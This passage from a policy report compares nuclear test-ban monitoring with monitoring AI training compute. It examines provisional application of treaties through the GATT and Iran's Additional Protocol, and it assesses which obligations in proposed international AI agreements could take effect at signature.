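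The United States is also trying to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground chemical explosion for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026).

As of December 2026, the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the allegation. The network narrowed the dispute by ruling out a large, unconcealed Chinese test. But a government that wanted a reason to resume testing could still cite the allegation.

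### What has to wait for entry into force

Floyd pointed out in his second statement that the treaty has ways to deal with disputed claims and small explosions, but that states can use them only once it is in force. The most important is on-site inspection. If a party asked for one and the treaty's Executive Council approved, inspectors would search the area for radioactive gas, aftershocks and signs of a cavity. The council will have 51 members, elected by the parties' conference (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). Until the treaty is in force, there are no parties to elect the council, so no one can approve an inspection.

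The CTBTO has prepared for inspections anyway. It scheduled a six-week exercise in Namibia for October and November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. By the end of 2025, it had 236 people in training or on its list of stand-in inspectors, but the signatories were still drafting the manual for real inspections, 29 years after they founded the commission. Exercises can help inspectors maintain their skills, but they do not give anyone the right to enter Lop Nur.

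No one can yet make a formal finding that a state has broken the treaty. Once it is in force, its parties could meet to consider a suspected violation, recommend collective measures and refer the case to the United Nations. For now, the commission and its head can only express concern, and each government draws its own conclusion.

The network also depends on host states to keep sending data from their stations. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test range released radioactivity. Within days, four Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to Vienna. The operators reported communication problems, and at least two of the stations later resumed transmission. But a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. Whatever the cause, the commission could not compel Russia to restore the connection.

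China has drawn similar complaints. The US State Department said in a 2020 report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. China announced its first certified stations only in 2017, two decades after the commission began work, and the CTBTO certified another there in 2025.

The commission has tried to secure its access by signing agreements with individual host states on matters such as maintenance, customs and its legal immunities. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed an agreement and 42 have one in force. Hosts without one in force may cooperate just as well, but the commission has less legal protection if they stop.

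Some gaps have practical causes. Host states must pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, and several developing countries have had trouble doing so. In 2025 the network's communication links were available 96.6% of the time, short of the 99.5% target, largely because of power cuts and maintenance.

### Detecting explosions and detecting AI training

Shock waves from a nuclear explosion cross borders. The signal from Lop Nur reached Kazakhstan, so China could not have stopped the network from recording it by switching off its own stations. An AI training run consists of arithmetic inside a building, and a sensor in a neighbouring country cannot detect it.

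Satellites can photograph a large data centre's construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and outsiders can sometimes estimate how much electricity it uses or how many chips its owner has bought. This evidence shows roughly how much computing the site could do, but not what it is doing. The same chips could be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Outside monitoring could therefore suggest that a country has no site large enough for a forbidden training run, but it could not show that a country with such a site is obeying a training compute threshold.

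To learn more, a monitoring body would need the owner or the government to grant it access to the data centre or to reliable records from the machines inside. The host would also have more to lose than under the test ban. A seismic station records how the ground moves, and its host can use the data to study earthquakes, whereas a monitor in a data centre could expose a company's methods, its customers' information or military work. The five recognised nuclear powers host test ban stations, but this is weak evidence that the United States or China would open data centres to foreigners.

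A refusal to report would also do more damage to AI monitoring. When the Russian stations stopped sending data in 2019, other countries' stations could still collect air that had passed over Russia. If one data centre stopped reporting, no other site could supply the missing information. Other governments could notice the gap and treat it as a warning, but they would not know what had happened inside the data centre.

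The test ban also has a more stable threshold than a limit on training computation would. A 500-tonne explosion will release the same energy in twenty years, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A network designed to detect training runs above a certain size could therefore miss more of the dangerous ones over time. Better instruments and analysis have allowed the test ban's network to detect smaller events than it once could.

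AI would in some ways be easier to monitor than nuclear tests. An explosion is over in an instant and its xenon soon decays, but a large training run lasts for weeks or months, so a warning might arrive in time for governments to stop it. The largest training sites are also in only a few countries, so a monitoring body could begin with agreements covering those sites instead of negotiating with 89 host countries. But those few countries have the most to hide, and each would be hard to replace.

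An AI body could also test its methods sooner. The test ban network had to wait for a North Korean nuclear test to try its methods on a real nuclear explosion. AI companies could volunteer some of their sites, carry out runs of a known size and see whether the monitors measured them correctly. The results would show how well the equipment works when the owner cooperates, but not when the owner is trying to deceive the monitors.

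As with the test ban, states could build an AI monitoring body and share its data with all signatories before their treaty was in force. But that body would find violations harder to detect. The test ban network achieved so much without inspections because it could gather most of its evidence from outside the country under suspicion. An AI body with no right to inspect would have little beyond satellite pictures, purchase records and whatever its host countries agreed to show it.

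Signatories who wanted more would have to make the right of access binding before the treaty entered into force, as the members of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did in 1992. The test ban treaty has no clause on provisional application, and its signatories have never agreed to apply its inspection articles early. An AI treaty would need such an agreement much more than the test ban did, at least between the countries with the largest data centres.

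## Whether early arrangements last and lead to ratification

A right to inspect data centres from the day of signature would be much less useful if the host country could cancel it a few months later. Supporters and critics of early application disagree about how long such arrangements last and whether they make ratification more or less likely.

Supporters expect governments to form habits once a treaty applies provisionally, as officials write procedures, companies adjust their plans and other countries begin to rely on the results. A parliament can then vote on a treaty it has already seen working. The International Law Commission similarly says that provisional application generally serves to prepare for a treaty's entry into force or make it easier.

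Critics expect early application to remove the pressure to ratify. A government that already has most of what it wanted from a treaty has little reason to risk losing a vote on it. The EU-Canada agreement, still provisional after nine years, is consistent with this view. Duties applied early also remain easy to drop, as when Russia left the Energy Charter Treaty with 60 days' notice.

Waiting does not guarantee ratification either. The nuclear test ban treaty has stalled for thirty years without provisional application. Writers on AI governance have hardly examined how early application affects ratification, so the evidence comes from other kinds of treaties.

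### How a state stops applying a treaty early

Under Article 25(2) of the Vienna Convention, a state can stop applying a treaty provisionally by telling the other states that it will not become a party. It need not give a reason. Unless the states have agreed on a notice period, its duties can end as soon as the others receive the message.

Under Guideline 9, a state may also stop applying a treaty provisionally for other reasons, as long as it notifies the other states. The International Law Commission gives the example of a government that still intends to join later. This makes leaving politically easier, since a government could, for example, drop an AI limit during an election year without admitting that it had given up on the treaty.

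A state that leaves an early arrangement remains responsible for its earlier breaches. If it allowed a forbidden training run in March and left in June, other states could still bring a claim over that run, but they could not object to a new run in July.

The Commission left out a general notice period to keep the procedure flexible and because it had found little practice to base one on, but it said that treaties creating institutions warrant advance notice. Drafters who set their own period have often made it shorter than the one for leaving after ratification.

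| Agreement | Notice to stop provisional application | Notice to leave once in force |
|---|---|---|
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade | 60 days | Six months |
| Energy Charter Treaty | 60 days | One year, after the first five years |
| US-Marshall Islands agreement on searching ships for weapons | None | One year |
| EU-Jordan agreement on scientific cooperation | None stated | Six months |

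A notice period gives other governments time to persuade a country not to leave a treaty. In March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. After talks with the United States, it suspended the decision with one day to go. The notice period did not work the second time, in January 2003, when North Korea again announced its withdrawal and argued that it had only one day of notice left.

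A long notice period for withdrawal would strengthen an early AI obligation, but it would also strengthen the democratic objection, because a parliament that rejected the treaty could not release the country from the obligation immediately. Drafters could address this by setting a short notice period for a state whose parliament has voted against ratification and a longer one for any other withdrawal.

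Some duties can also continue after a party leaves. The UN Secretariat notes that if either side decides not to conclude the EU-Jordan agreement, joint projects already under way continue until they are finished. A similar clause in an AI treaty could require a state to complete an incident investigation it had begun with others.

### Provisional trade rules that lasted 48 years

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) eventually replaced, is one of the longest-lived examples of provisional application. In 1947, 23 governments agreed to cut tariffs and limit other trade barriers, and they planned to fold the agreement into a new International Trade Organization. Several delegations warned that full entry into force might take a long time, and the negotiators wanted early proof of the benefits, according to the WTO's *Provisional Application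 of the General Agreement*.

Eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, agreed to apply GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948 if all eight signed by 15 November 1947. Each therefore knew that the other seven would start at the same time. Rivals in AI would want the same assurance.

The planned trade organisation never came into being. Negotiators finished its charter in March 1948, but the US president later announced that he would not seek ratification, and Congress never voted on the charter, as *From GATT to WTO* recounts.

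GATT could still have entered into force on its own once governments representing 85% of its members' trade had formally accepted it. Only Liberia and Haiti ever did, and Liberia left GATT in 1953, according to the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*. Haiti accounted for 0.1% of the trade. The United States and Britain each accounted for about a fifth, so either could keep GATT provisional by not accepting it.

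The WTO records discussions of making GATT permanent in 1955, 1965, 1977 and 1990, so McRae (2021), in *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, slightly overstates the point in writing that nobody tried to do so until the negotiations that created the WTO. In 1955 the members agreed that a government could formally accept GATT and keep its older, conflicting laws, provided that it listed the main ones and the members reviewed its progress every year. No government took up the offer. The provisional arrangement already let governments keep those laws without listing them, so formal acceptance would have brought more scrutiny and few new benefits. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that a comfortable provisional arrangement weakens the case for ratifying.

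Governments had to apply GATT's tariff cuts in full, but they had to apply its general rules, such as those on quotas and discriminatory taxes, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Without this exemption for existing laws, parliaments would have had to change many laws before GATT could start.

The exemption's wording resembles the limitation clause in the Energy Charter Treaty, but according to the WTO, GATT's members and dispute panels gave it a much more definite meaning. A 1949 ruling limited it to laws that existed on 30 October 1947. Countries that joined later normally used the date of their own accession protocol. The law also had to leave ministers no choice, so a government that could comply with GATT without changing or breaking its laws had to do so. In a 1992 dispute over beer and wine, the United States relied on the exemption, and the panel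 required it to prove that the exemption applied.

The most useful decision concerned an American copyright rule, the Manufacturing Clause, which since 1891 had protected American printers by restricting imports of certain books printed abroad. In 1976 Congress set the clause to expire in July 1982, but when the date came it postponed the expiry. A GATT panel ruled in 1984 that the exemption did not allow this, even if the law was no more restrictive than it had been in 1947. The panel read the exemption as a "one-way street", meaning that a government could keep an old law or bring it closer to GATT's rules, but could not then move it back.

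An AI treaty could include the same rule. A state might exempt its existing laws when it signed, but it could not restore any exemption it later gave up. That would give legal force to the habits that supporters hope for, at least while the state continued to apply the treaty. The risk is that old exemptions survive for decades. According to *From GATT to WTO*, the GATT clause let the United States promote freer trade or break the rules when it found that politically or economically necessary.

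Members could leave GATT with 60 days' notice, but few did. The WTO's *Article XXXI Withdrawal* lists only the Republic of China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia, which left between 1950 and 1953. McRae notes that membership had grown to 128 by the time the WTO absorbed GATT.

A fully binding treaty, the WTO agreement, eventually replaced the provisional GATT. It entered into force on 1 January 1995, and GATT's members had decided that the old arrangement would end a year later. SUNS's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* shows that the new version of GATT left out the clauses on provisional application and the general exemption for existing laws. The short notice period for leaving the old GATT may have helped bring about the change. Raghavan (1994), in *US to Give Notice to Quit GATT 1947*, reported that the United States planned to leave as soon as Congress had approved the new rules,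 while other governments were still discussing a gradual transition. A government that stayed in the old agreement would no longer have shared it with its largest trading partner.

GATT is strong evidence that an early arrangement can last, but weak evidence that one leads to ratification within a useful time. It is also a favourable case for lasting, because a member that left could expose its exporters to higher tariffs. By contrast, a government that abandons a training compute threshold frees its developers from it, while much of the added danger falls on other countries. Incident reporting is closer to GATT, because a state that stopped sending reports could expect to stop receiving them.

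### Iran's Additional Protocol

Iran has twice applied a nuclear inspection agreement without having ratified it, and it stopped both times. The agreement, called an Additional Protocol, extends the inspections that most countries accept under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checks nuclear material at sites the country has declared. Under an Additional Protocol, the country must also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can ask to visit places the country has not declared, usually with a day's notice.

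Iran signed its protocol on 18 December 2003, after the exposure of secret nuclear facilities. It had promised Britain, France and Germany to follow the protocol while ratification was pending. Iran called this step voluntary, so it was probably closer to a political commitment than to provisional application. On 4 February 2006 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and within days Iran stopped following the protocol, ending an arrangement that had lasted about 26 months.

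Inspectors could still visit declared facilities, but they lost the wider reports and the right to look elsewhere. By 2008 the IAEA was warning that its knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme was shrinking. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, under construction inside a mountain at Fordow. The protocol would not necessarily have exposed the plant sooner, because inspectors must know where to look before they can ask for access. Without the protocol, though, they had no right to visit a suspected site that Iran had not declared.

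Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran began applying the protocol again on 16 January 2016, this time using the protocol's own clause on provisional application. The deal did not require Iran's government to seek ratification until October 2023, when the US government was also due to ask Congress to end certain sanctions permanently. Each side had chosen to see how the other behaved before making its own commitments harder to reverse.

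The early obligation produced information that ordinary inspections would probably have missed. In February 2019 inspectors took samples at an undeclared warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran and found particles of processed uranium. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more undeclared sites. Iran refused for months but agreed in August, and samples from both sites also contained uranium particles.

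The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, after the assassination of a senior nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the protocol unless the sanctions were eased. Iran gave the IAEA eight days' notice and stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, after 61 months. It described the step as ending voluntary measures and did not renounce the protocol.

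Inspectors lost access to undeclared places again. On the same day Iran also stopped the extra monitoring required by the 2015 deal, which had covered the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Under a temporary arrangement with the IAEA, some cameras kept recording, but Iran held the footage and never handed it over. In June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed. The IAEA later reported that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges and key parts Iran had made in the meantime. Even if inspectors returned with full rights, they would have to work from estimates.

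A gap in AI monitoring could do similar damage. If monitors lost track of a country's advanced chips for a year, they might never establish where the chips had been or which models developers had trained on them. An AI treaty should require a withdrawing state to keep monitoring equipment running during the notice period and to give other states the records up to its last day in the treaty. A state acting in bad faith could refuse, but refusing would breach the treaty and give other states a clear warning.

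Neither of Iran's early arrangements led to ratification. Iran's parliament ordered the government to stop applying the protocol because Iran was no longer receiving the benefits it had been promised. The critics' explanation, that parliaments neglect to ratify an agreement that is already working, therefore fits only partly. GATT's members, by contrast, kept gaining from one another's tariff cuts. The comparison suggests that early arrangements last while each side still gains from them, and that their legal form matters less.

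### An illustrative calculation

How long an arrangement must last to be worth having depends on how far ahead governments are looking. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates. It compares the expected number of months in which an obligation applies, called months of cover, if states wait for ratification and if they start early:

waiting: p(H − T)

early application: qH + (1 − q)D

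- H is the period that governments care about, in months from signature.
- T is how many months ratification takes if states wait and it succeeds.
- p is the probability that it succeeds if they wait.
- q is the probability that early application lasts for the whole period, whether or not the states ratify along the way.
- D is how many months early application lasts if it collapses.

Suppose p is 0.5, T is 36, q is 0.3 and D is 12. Waiting has a 50% chance of producing a lasting obligation after three years. Early application has a 30% chance of lasting and otherwise collapses after a year. Setting q below p assumes the critics are right that early application makes lasting commitment less likely.

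| Period (H) | Waiting | Early application |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 12 months of cover | 26.4 |
| 132 months | 48 | 48 |
| 240 months | 102 | 80.4 |

Early application does better than waiting over five years but worse over twenty, and the two break even at eleven years. Early application puts the obligations into effect three years sooner, but waiting gives them a better chance of lasting, and that advantage grows with time.

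The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions. If a failed arrangement lasted 60 months instead of 12, about as long as Iran's second one did, the break-even point would move from 132 months to 300 (25 years). If q were at least as high as p, early application would do better than waiting over any period. Even over 240 months, q would need to reach only about 0.39 for early application to match waiting.

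The formula treats every month as equally valuable, although one month without a limit might be enough for a developer to train a system that nobody can withdraw. It assumes that early duties are as strong as the full treaty's and that other states can check both equally well. It also assumes that a ratified obligation lasts for the rest of the period, although states sometimes leave ratified treaties. The formula leaves out the chance that states restart a failed arrangement, as Iran did after ten years, or ratify after a collapse. It also leaves out the harm from the collapse itself, which could set off a race between developers who had been waiting for the limit to end.

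### Planning for the end of an AI agreement

A compute limit may need to end even if it works, because developers might learn to train more powerful systems safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states should plan for this. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties it reviews specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a single state could leave.

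Finke recommends a limit that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and the members would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

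The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a rival could catch up. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips and starting to build a large data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began would be free of the limit by the time the site was ready. Four months is twice GATT's 60 days but still fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

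A five-year term strengthens the case for starting early. If the term ran from signature and ratification took three years, waiting for ratification would leave only two years of protection. With the numbers in the illustrative example, early application would provide more than twice as much expected cover as waiting. If the term instead began at entry into force, the treaty could still last five years, but its protection would start later.

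An expiry date also answers part of the critics' complaint, because governments cannot keep an arrangement in force without deciding to renew it. But Finke points out that developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend its last months preparing larger runs, and that companies would know exactly when to lobby against renewal. Both problems would probably be worse if the provisional period had its own, shorter deadline.

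Finke also assumes that, without technical means of stopping one another, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weaker safeguard when everyone knows an obligation is provisional, because leaving it looks less like breaking a promise. States could make leaving more damaging to their reputations by publicly committing to a date for their ratification votes when they start to apply the treaty.

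### What evidence would settle the dispute

Counts of later ratifications do not show which side is right. According to the UN Secretariat, 29 participants declared that they would apply the 1993 International Cocoa Agreement provisionally, and 18 of them later ratified it, including nine that backdated their ratification to when they had started. But governments that volunteer to start early are probably keener than the rest and might have ratified anyway. The 1994 timber agreement never definitively entered into force, and its council kept extending it until a successor took over in December 2011.

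A better test would compare how quickly similar governments ratified similar treaties with and without provisional application. If supporters are right, ratifications should come faster once early application begins, especially where governments have already changed their laws. If critics are right, ratifications should slow down at that point and bunch together just before any deadline that would end early application. The deadline in the 1994 deep-sea mining agreement did not produce a vote in the United States, but researchers could check whether other signatories hurried to ratify before it.

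Parliamentary records would help to show whether early arrangements encourage or delay ratification. Ministers may have cited an arrangement's success as a reason to hold a vote or as a reason to postpone it.

None of this would show directly how governments treat AI obligations, but an early duty to report incidents could provide that evidence at fairly low risk. Some countries could start reporting at signature, while others would have to wait because of their constitutions. Researchers could then compare whether the early starters passed laws and held ratification votes sooner, though they would have to account for other differences between the countries. The clearest sign that reporting had become a habit would be a government that continued it after an election had replaced the ministers who agreed to it.

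## Which AI obligations could start early

Published proposals for AI treaties include many duties, from reporting incidents and announcing training runs to switching off data centres. These duties fall into four groups: sharing information, setting up verification, accepting inspections, and stopping or capping training. A duty is a good candidate for an early start if governments already have the legal power to carry it out and other states can check compliance with today's methods. The harm a country would do by dropping the duty later also matters.

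### Two proposals without a start date

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI's paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and companies could carry out smaller runs freely.

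These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model in 2024, three times the proposed maximum. Governments would also have to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft's fifteen articles include no provision on how the agreement enters into force and none allowing states to apply it provisionally. Yet some of its deadlines run from entry into force, including the 120 days governments have to register their chip clusters. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same gap. Its writers describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and expect governments to redraft it.

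The MIRI text has no clause on entry into force. If states adopted it unchanged, Article 24(2) of the Vienna Convention would apply, and the treaty would take effect once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. Only two states would need to consent if the United States and China negotiated it alone, but if fifty states negotiated it, any one of them could delay it. If entry into force took as long as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chip registers would be due 55 months after signature.

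States could make a separate agreement to apply some articles early, but the articles depend on a working agency. If the MIRI draft's approval rule applied at signature, before anyone had hired inspectors, no run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could lawfully start. Under the companion text, however, 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval, so every run in that range would go ahead if the agency had no staff to reply.

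The MIRI agreement's exit clause requires a state that leaves to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its chip clusters. During provisional application, a state could normally leave just by sending a notification, and keep its chips, unless the states had agreed to apply the exit clause early too.

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch a path in six stages, which they present as hypothetical:

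1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and data centres.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the pause to solve the safety problems.
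6. Governments allow superintelligence under safeguards.

This sequence starts with information and adds limits much later. But the early stages rely mostly on declarations and voluntary measures, so either government could abandon them without breaking a treaty.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a more flexible Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a training compute threshold and test models above it during development, rather than the treaty banning all runs above a fixed size. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause.

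A government might accept that rule more readily at signature, since it would stop nothing until someone found a danger. However, the rule depends on safety tests that Scholefield and colleagues consider immature. They also list provisions without drafting a treaty text or giving a start date. Most usefully for the question of timing, they say governments could soon introduce security and governance audits, incident reporting, and rules that make cloud computing companies identify their customers and report how much compute those customers use.

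### How the duties compare

| Duty | Legal power today | Checking today | Harm if a country stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Partial, and strongest in the EU | Good for very large sites, poor for small ones | Others lose new reports but keep the old ones |
| Building verification | Usually enough, given money | Easy, since states do the work together | Delay and the loss of trained staff |
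| Accepting inspections | Often only with the owner's consent | Inspectors see for themselves, but only where they may go | A gap in the record that may be permanent |
| Stopping or capping training | Almost none | Needs people or equipment on site | A dangerous model may remain after the lapse |

Building verification is the easiest to start, since it mostly takes money and staff. The other duties depend more on domestic law.

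### What existing law supplies

A government can share only what it knows, so an early duty to notify others depends on what companies must already report at home.

| Measure | What triggers it | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the model within two weeks, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports within 15 days |
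| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release |

The EU is the best prepared to start early. Its AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when the developer learns that it will, so the notice can arrive during training. The act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, so the EU could begin sharing soon after the treaty is signed. But the act covers models put on the European market, so a developer could train a model elsewhere for its own use without notifying the Commission.

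The two American state laws could supply incident reports but not advance notice of training, because neither requires companies to announce a training run before it begins. The reports go to state officials. California may pass them to the federal government, which would still have to decide whether to send them abroad. Congress could also override both laws.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, opens with a promise not to burden AI companies with regulation. Under the order, officials are to design a framework that lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on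 AI Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes.

Google and Microsoft voluntarily agreed, the month before the order, to give the government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a leading role in the testing, wants access to all models, but that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

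Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Congress could still pass a mandatory law, but under the order alone the United States could promise another government only the information that companies chose to give it, not a report on every model. Just Security makes the same complaint about domestic safety, arguing that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer who does not want to take part.

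Secrecy is another obstacle. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could not take part in joint testing under an AI treaty unless the framework changed.

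A chip register has an American precedent. President Biden's order on training runs, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), also required companies to report the location and computing power of very large computing clusters. The rule applied to clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The order has been revoked, but a later president could try to revive this rule.

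China's government has strong powers over AI services and already requires companies to register public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment. These rules apply to release, not training, but the government would probably find it easy to order Chinese developers to report planned training runs.

### How ready verification is

In 2023 the researcher Mauricio Baker concluded from nuclear arms control that governments should start with an incomplete verification system that they can easily improve. The technology in 2025 and 2026 supports that advice, because some verification methods work now and others may take years.

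Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of verification by feasibility. Customs and financial records come first, since they show who bought chips and where the chips went. Remote sensing is next, followed by inspections. Hardware that reports its own location or activity is the least ready.

These methods work better on larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can already find data centres with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be very hard to find. Under their timetable, governments would start monitoring sites above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would take up to two years to find clusters of 16 to 100. A state that followed this timetable would breach Article V of the draft agreement, which gives governments 120 days to find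 and consolidate all of these clusters.

Inspectors can learn what the chips in a data centre are doing by measuring its power use and network traffic, watching it with tamper-proof cameras, or repeating part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. They can also require slow cables between chips. These would hinder training, which needs chips to exchange data quickly, but would still let a company use its models to answer customers' questions.

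Chips that report on their own use would reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions able to withstand covert tampering by a capable government. They kept that range in November 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since the estimate. Less secure versions might be available within months. A 2025 report led by Baker identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance with AI rules, but found that many of the technologies still needed to be built or seriously tested.

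Just Security argues that testing finished models is most practical for assessing hacking ability. Testers can see whether a model exploits a software flaw, but experts disagree about how to measure whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The NSA's classified tests might therefore support an early exchange of warnings about dangerous models. But they cannot show how much compute a developer used, and other governments would have to trust results they could not reproduce.

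### Why inspections and caps are harder

Inspections can begin early if the owner of a data centre agrees, but compulsory ones usually need a law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors needed a warrant when a business refused to let them in. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress took 18 months to pass the law that let foreign inspectors visit private companies. An AI treaty that imposed inspections at signature would need such a law even sooner.

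Under the MIRI draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, up to 20 times a year. But that decision needs consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site. The companion text requires only a majority of a 15-member council, which is a much stronger rule but harder for the two governments to accept.

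A training cap is the hardest duty to apply early. None of the American or European measures described above limits the size of a training run, so most governments would need new legislation. Compliance is also difficult to check quickly, as the following times show. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for 10^24 FLOP, assuming that each H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in practice. Those for 10^26 FLOP are 100 times as long.

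| Size of site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 H100s | 4 months | 32 years |

A large site could exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in an afternoon, well before inspectors could arrive on 24 hours' notice. Training a far more powerful model would take longer, which would give other governments more time. But enforcing the cap would require permanent monitoring at every large site from the day the cap took effect.

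Delay also weakens a cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. If this continued and a treaty took as long to enter into force as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, a training run at the cap would by then produce a model that would have needed about six times as much compute when the treaty was signed. With the Chemical Weapons Convention's delay, the figure would be about a hundred times. If a cap takes effect only after ratification, the treaty therefore needs a quick way to lower it. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits for 30 days without approval, but that power would be hard to reconcile with parliamentary control if it applied before ratification.

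### A clause that starts in stages

States could avoid much of this trouble by starting with information and leaving the cap until later. An illustrative clause might read:

1. Each State shall apply this clause provisionally from the day it signs. It may postpone a duty only by stating, when it signs, which existing law prevents it or which new law it needs.
2. Each State shall notify the other signatories 30 days before a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP begins on its territory. If a run is already under way, or due to begin within 30 days of signature, it shall notify them at once. It shall report a serious AI incident within 72 hours of learning of it.
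3. Within 120 days of signing, each State shall give the others a register of all sites on its territory with computing power above that of 10,000 H100s. It shall update the register every 90 days. For military and intelligence sites, it may give only the total number of chips.
4. A State may invite inspectors to a registered site on terms it has agreed with the owner.
5. The treaty's limits on training shall apply to a State only after it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force for it.
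6. A State may end provisional application on 90 days' notice. It shall provide a final register when it leaves, and shall continue to protect other States' confidential information.

The notification threshold is the one California already uses, so the largest American developers should know how to count towards it. It is 10,000 times higher than the MIRI draft's threshold for reports, which must include all the training code and access to the data. For a notification, a government would need to give only the developer's name, the site, the start date and the expected compute.

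The size limit for the register matches what outsiders can probably detect. It also fits the notification threshold, because a site with 10,000 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP on its own. A company could still get around both rules by linking several smaller sites.

### The first 120 days

Take a country that already has a law requiring companies to report this information, and a developer there with a site of 50,000 H100s.

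| Days after signature | The government | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Opens a contact office and tells other states about large runs already under way | Reports its current runs and names an official to deal with the government |
| 11 to 30 | Asks for plans and chip counts, and sends out the first advance notices | Counts its chips and estimates the compute of each planned run |
| 31 to 60 | Compares the chip counts with sales, customs and electricity records | Corrects errors and waits for the notice period to end |
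| 61 to 119 | Arranges a trial inspection, if the developer agrees | Carries out the run and shows inspectors the agreed measurements |
| 120 | Exchanges registers with other states and compares theirs with satellite images | Begins preparing its first 90-day update |

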